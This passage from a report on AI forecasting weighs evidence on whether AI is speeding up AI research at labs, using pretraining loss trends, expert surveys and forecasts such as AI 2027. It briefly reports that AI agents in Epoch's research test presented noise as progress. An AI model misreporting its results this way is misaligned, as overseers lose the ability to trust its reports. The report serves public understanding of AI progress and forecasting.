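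Cotra's calculation depends on extra thought partly replacing experiments. In Cotra's model, making researchers' work ten times as fast makes the search for better methods about 3.2 times as fast. In the 20-day project, the same help gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times, from 20 days to 11, because the experiments still take ten. If thought cannot replace experiments, AI help with researchers' work could never make methods improve 2.7 times as fast, and something else must have contributed to the doubling. The companies know how many experiments their researchers now run for each useful discovery, and publishing that number would help show whether thought is replacing experiments.

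The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also relied on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This estimate was the group's main evidence for shortening its forecasts on November 10. Making such an estimate requires separating AI's contribution from everything else that changed at the laboratory, which is hardly possible with public data.

### An older explanation

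Training models to reason might explain Anthropic's acceleration, even if AI did not speed up the company's research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, can teach it to work through long chains of reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup.

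Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and more computation before models answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that test, models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasized. Faster progress on an index may therefore partly reflect what developers chose to train models to do.

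METR's view overlaps with this explanation, since METR also thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The two views differ on why the faster pace has continued. Time should help to distinguish them. A new training method would raise a company's pace of progress to a new constant rate, while AI feedback should keep increasing the pace if it is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. A year of data is too short to tell a faster constant pace from continued acceleration, particularly if one new model caused a jump.

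### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before it learns to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

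If a model gave the correct next token probabilities of 50, 80 and 25 percent in three predictions, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss would be their average, 0.77. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

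These numbers are small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a year of progress at the old rate makes the correct text about nine times as probable, while a year at the new rate makes it about six million times as probable. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model has become. Each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power, so one would expect the line to flatten rather than steepen.

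But the old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Part of the sevenfold change therefore reflects how little pretraining had improved before.

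gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that doesn't need AI researchers. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman had described the model released around the bend in the line as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

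Better data could also lower the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models by test scores rather than loss and used far less computing power than a frontier company does, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI. But OpenAI measured loss on code, and a model trained on more or better code would predict code better even if it had not improved at much else.

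Some of the acceleration might not be real. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Some models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average unless OpenAI corrected for it. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the line is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training computation instead of date, which would help to show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of computing power or used more of it. Even a gain in efficiency could have come from people's work, so that chart could not by itself measure AI's contribution.

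Kaplan (2026) emphasizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also does not capture the later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. Faisal (2026) warns in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of different companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Readers cannot tell which company's model predicts text better.

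Pretraining loss doesn't capture all of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, while Epoch's capability index and a similar one from METR did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, so a model might predict each token much better but gain less from a long chain of reasoning.

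A faster fall in loss is a sign that OpenAI's pretraining changed, but it is only weak evidence that AI caused the change or that the company's models are now improving seven times as fast.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

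On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report if both concern overall speed. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models than that report covered, or using "recursive self-improvement" for any use of AI in building AI. His interview remark also gives less detail than a measured trend would.

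Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so a laboratory might need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major cause of the laboratory's gains even though progress hadn't visibly sped up. A steady rate of progress therefore doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, and a faster rate at Anthropic doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. To measure AI's contribution, one needs to know how fast the laboratory would have improved without it.

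### Why the tests and the companies disagree

The agents in Epoch's test could not match one good human idea, yet METR thinks AI help has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. Both can be true because the tests measure whether AI can do research without people, while the company data show how fast people progress with AI. A research assistant who never had a publishable idea could still greatly speed up a laboratory whose researchers had more ideas than time to try them.

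AI research also consists of many kinds of work. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far AI automates each. AI could take over much of the coding and data preparation while people still chose the research questions. In that case, the test results and the companies' reports would both be accurate, but the work left to people would limit the eventual gain.

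The systems differ too. Epoch's main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, while METR's data extended to unreleased models in October. Companies can also spend far more on computing than a nonprofit. More attempts and experiments might have improved the agents' results, but would not have stopped them from presenting noise as progress.

The measurements could also overstate or understate progress. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, on which models can practice against an automatic check. Progress on messier work may have been slower, which would narrow the gap between Anthropic's figures and the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a fixed set of tests may miss some progress at the highest capability levels.

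An experiment inside a company would do more to settle the question than another index. The company could pick some research teams at random, limit them to year-old AI models for two months, and compare how much they and the other teams improved training efficiency. It would have to give both groups the same computing power for experiments and judge their results at a large enough scale. A company that believes it is in a race has a reason to refuse, since the experiment would slow some of its researchers. But it would learn how much its spending on AI assistance is worth, and it would lose little if that assistance matters as little as Google DeepMind reported in October.

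Comparing laboratories takes fewer resources but is less precise. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace and left Google DeepMind's unchanged, Anthropic should gain on Google DeepMind each year by about a year's progress at the old pace. Evaluators would find a gap that large hard to miss if they could test both companies' unreleased models on the same tasks. If no such gap appeared, either the doubling was temporary or Google DeepMind had sped up too.

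## Surveys and forecasts

A forecast about advanced AI can concern a date, such as the year when AI matches people at every task, or an interval, such as the time from then until AI far surpasses them. One person might expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060, while another expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence six months later. The second person expects AGI later but has more reason to think that a few months' lead would decide the race.

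### A survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecast dates are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 was only seven months old at the time. But the survey still shows how much the answers depend on wording, because randomly chosen groups got different versions of the same question.

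One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated the same for "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to consider feasibility, not whether employers would adopt the machines.

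| Milestone | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers' combined forecast put machines that could do every occupation 69 years after machines that could do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and the first milestone would presumably bring the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, which already showed a large gap. The survey's 352 respondents put full automation of labor 122 years away.

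Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work, or adoption by employers, despite the instructions.

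A 2018 survey gives some support to the explanation about hard cases. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 90 percent of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50. If the last few tasks take that much longer, a person who pictures typical tasks will give a much earlier date than one who pictures the hardest job.

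The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of Grace's respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50 percent chance of being reached, and the rest gave the chance that it would be reached by a stated year. For machines that could do every task, the first form produced a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second after 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the shift was probably real because both surveys combined the two forms.

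Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and 30 years after it could do every task. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance after two years and a 60 percent chance after 30. If the chance rises in a straight line between those answers, it reaches 50 percent after about 24 years. Respondents also gave roughly even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years.

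Researchers' answers about the interval have barely changed since 2016, although their forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. One likely reason for the difference is that they had seen AI get better at tasks but had seen it do almost no AI research.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

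The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' 2050 date therefore implies even odds by then only if AGI arrives this century. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and by the same rough calculation it reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

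The question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what AI can do. Experts already disagree about whether AGI exists, so it could take them years to agree that it does after it is built. A footnote to the results makes the target even less clear by defining AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that AI progress had been "rapid", and presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because someone certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" must also be certain that most will not. Readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after critics pointed this out.

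### Rival milestones

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, compare the milestones that forecasters use. Four of them differ considerably:

- Economic task completion means doing most economically valuable work at or above human level.
- Dominance over top experts means matching or beating the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
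- Cognitive equivalence means matching a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities, as in the AGI Score.
- Transformative growth means changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by making it grow ten times as fast.

A system could reach cognitive equivalence and still be worse at accounting than most accountants. It could also outperform every expert while economic growth stayed ordinary for years, if companies were slow to use it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

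Forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has to use verifiable criteria, which set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the time from AGI to superintelligence, and a low bar for AGI makes that time longer.

Definitions are easy to confuse, and the review itself confuses two of them. One chapter describes the 2047 forecast as the date when machines could do most professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey, whereas Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the human researchers who checked it evidently missed the error.

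### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the best human team and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best people at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

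They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up people's work, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each capability point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
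| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, on people's reports of their own productivity, or on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

The February 2027 date is the most doubtful. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. Keeping only the runs that match November is reasonable if the model was sound apart from some wrong numbers. But if the model is wrong about how AI research works, a run that matches November may still be wrong about February. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm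 conclusion.

Forecasts for the two milestones also imply how soon the second will follow the first. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI by then, they expect the second milestone to be reached by that date in five of every seven cases in which the first is. The second milestone is still only expert level in every field, and Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence.

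Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks better systems would follow soon after such a researcher, because a company could use it to build them.

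| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50 percent by 2047 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent before 2028 |
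| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

Wording cannot explain all of these differences. Beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard as beating a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks, yet the AI Futures Project expects the first about two decades before the institute's experts expect AGI. The experts answered six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, but they would have to change their forecasts a lot to close the gap.

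### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Some forecasters expect human-level AI to take longer. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In late 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI "a decade away". Sarma and colleagues report that people who think deep learning needs replacing altogether tend to put AGI in the 2050s or later.

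Others accept that AI could automate research soon but expect superintelligence to take much longer. In what Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" view, superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of diminishing returns or shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight. Someone with this view could agree that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect superintelligence in 2037 or later. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI advances from automating coding to superintelligence within 2027.

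A takeoff described as "slow" can also be quite fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow only if it lasts decades or centuries. A three-year transition to superintelligence would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be part of a slow takeoff by Christiano's.

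Another group expects powerful AI fairly soon but little economic change before the 2040s. This view does not rule out an intelligence explosion inside a company.

### Track records

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because there is no agreed arrival to check forecasts against, but forecasters do have track records on nearer events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

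Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, was more bullish than most, but he underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November.

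The institute's panel also underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. Its experts predicted that the longest 80 percent horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

These misses are a good reason to expect faster progress on tests and sales than most forecasters did, but they are weaker evidence about AGI, which depends on the skills that AI learns last. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar split in software. Its author had expected models' time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times METR's figure, but it was about 20 times. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was shorter than METR's figure.

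Predictions of rapid change have failed too. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger is anonymous, and its success rate is not representative because it selects the loudest claims. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that forecast precise enough to test and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

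*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many specific numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's one-year transition to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the grade mostly reflected test scores and data-center construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's effect on researchers' productivity was only 17 percent as large as predicted.

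The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research, so that effect matters more than the average grade. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers in 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

### Who answers, and what they have read

Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, even with a $50 reward. Grace's team looked for signs that the others would have answered differently and found nothing that would change the results much. Other surveys have had less balanced samples. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 people in a well-known earlier survey had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the field's most-cited authors. People who choose to work on AGI may be more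 likely to think it is close. In the 2018 survey, the conference respondents had attended affected every forecast.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters are also self-selected, since few people would spend years forecasting an intelligence explosion they thought was remote. But they may have started the work because they noticed something others had missed, so self-selection alone does not make them wrong.

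Shared evidence is harder to correct for. Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that surveys, markets and models have all moved toward earlier dates, but they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be related. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their forecasts in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which he thinks they should have done months earlier based on what the companies were already saying. If ten forecasters change their dates after reading the same document, their revisions should count as one new piece of evidence.

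Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's law was the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular rate. Chipmakers used it as a schedule because each company expected its rivals to keep to it. A forecast of superhuman AI by 2028 could lead a company to spend more to avoid building it second.

Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, which may explain part of the surveys' results. Respondents to the 2023 survey and the institute's 2026 panel both put their milestones 24 years away. But two earlier surveys fall outside that range. Grace's respondents in 2016 put human-level AI 45 years away, and respondents to a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put it 41 years away.

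### Changed dates and changed milestones

Kokotajlo's forecasts show how a series of years can mislead. Headlines could list them as 2027, then 2030, then 2028, then 2027 again, without distinguishing the most likely year from the median. When he and his co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), 2027 was the single most likely year. His median at the time was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next three years 15 percent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029 because the cumulative chance does not reach 50 percent until the end of that year.

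By April 2026 the forecast was for a different milestone, an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four to seven months, that alone brings the date forward by roughly six to eleven months, out of a total change of about a year and a half.

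The group later acknowledged that this method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), it admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. It also added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The November change was different because the milestone stayed the same and the forecasters changed their minds about when it would be reached. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and in November he and his co-authors thought one likely in 2027. METR's study of a single company influenced them most.
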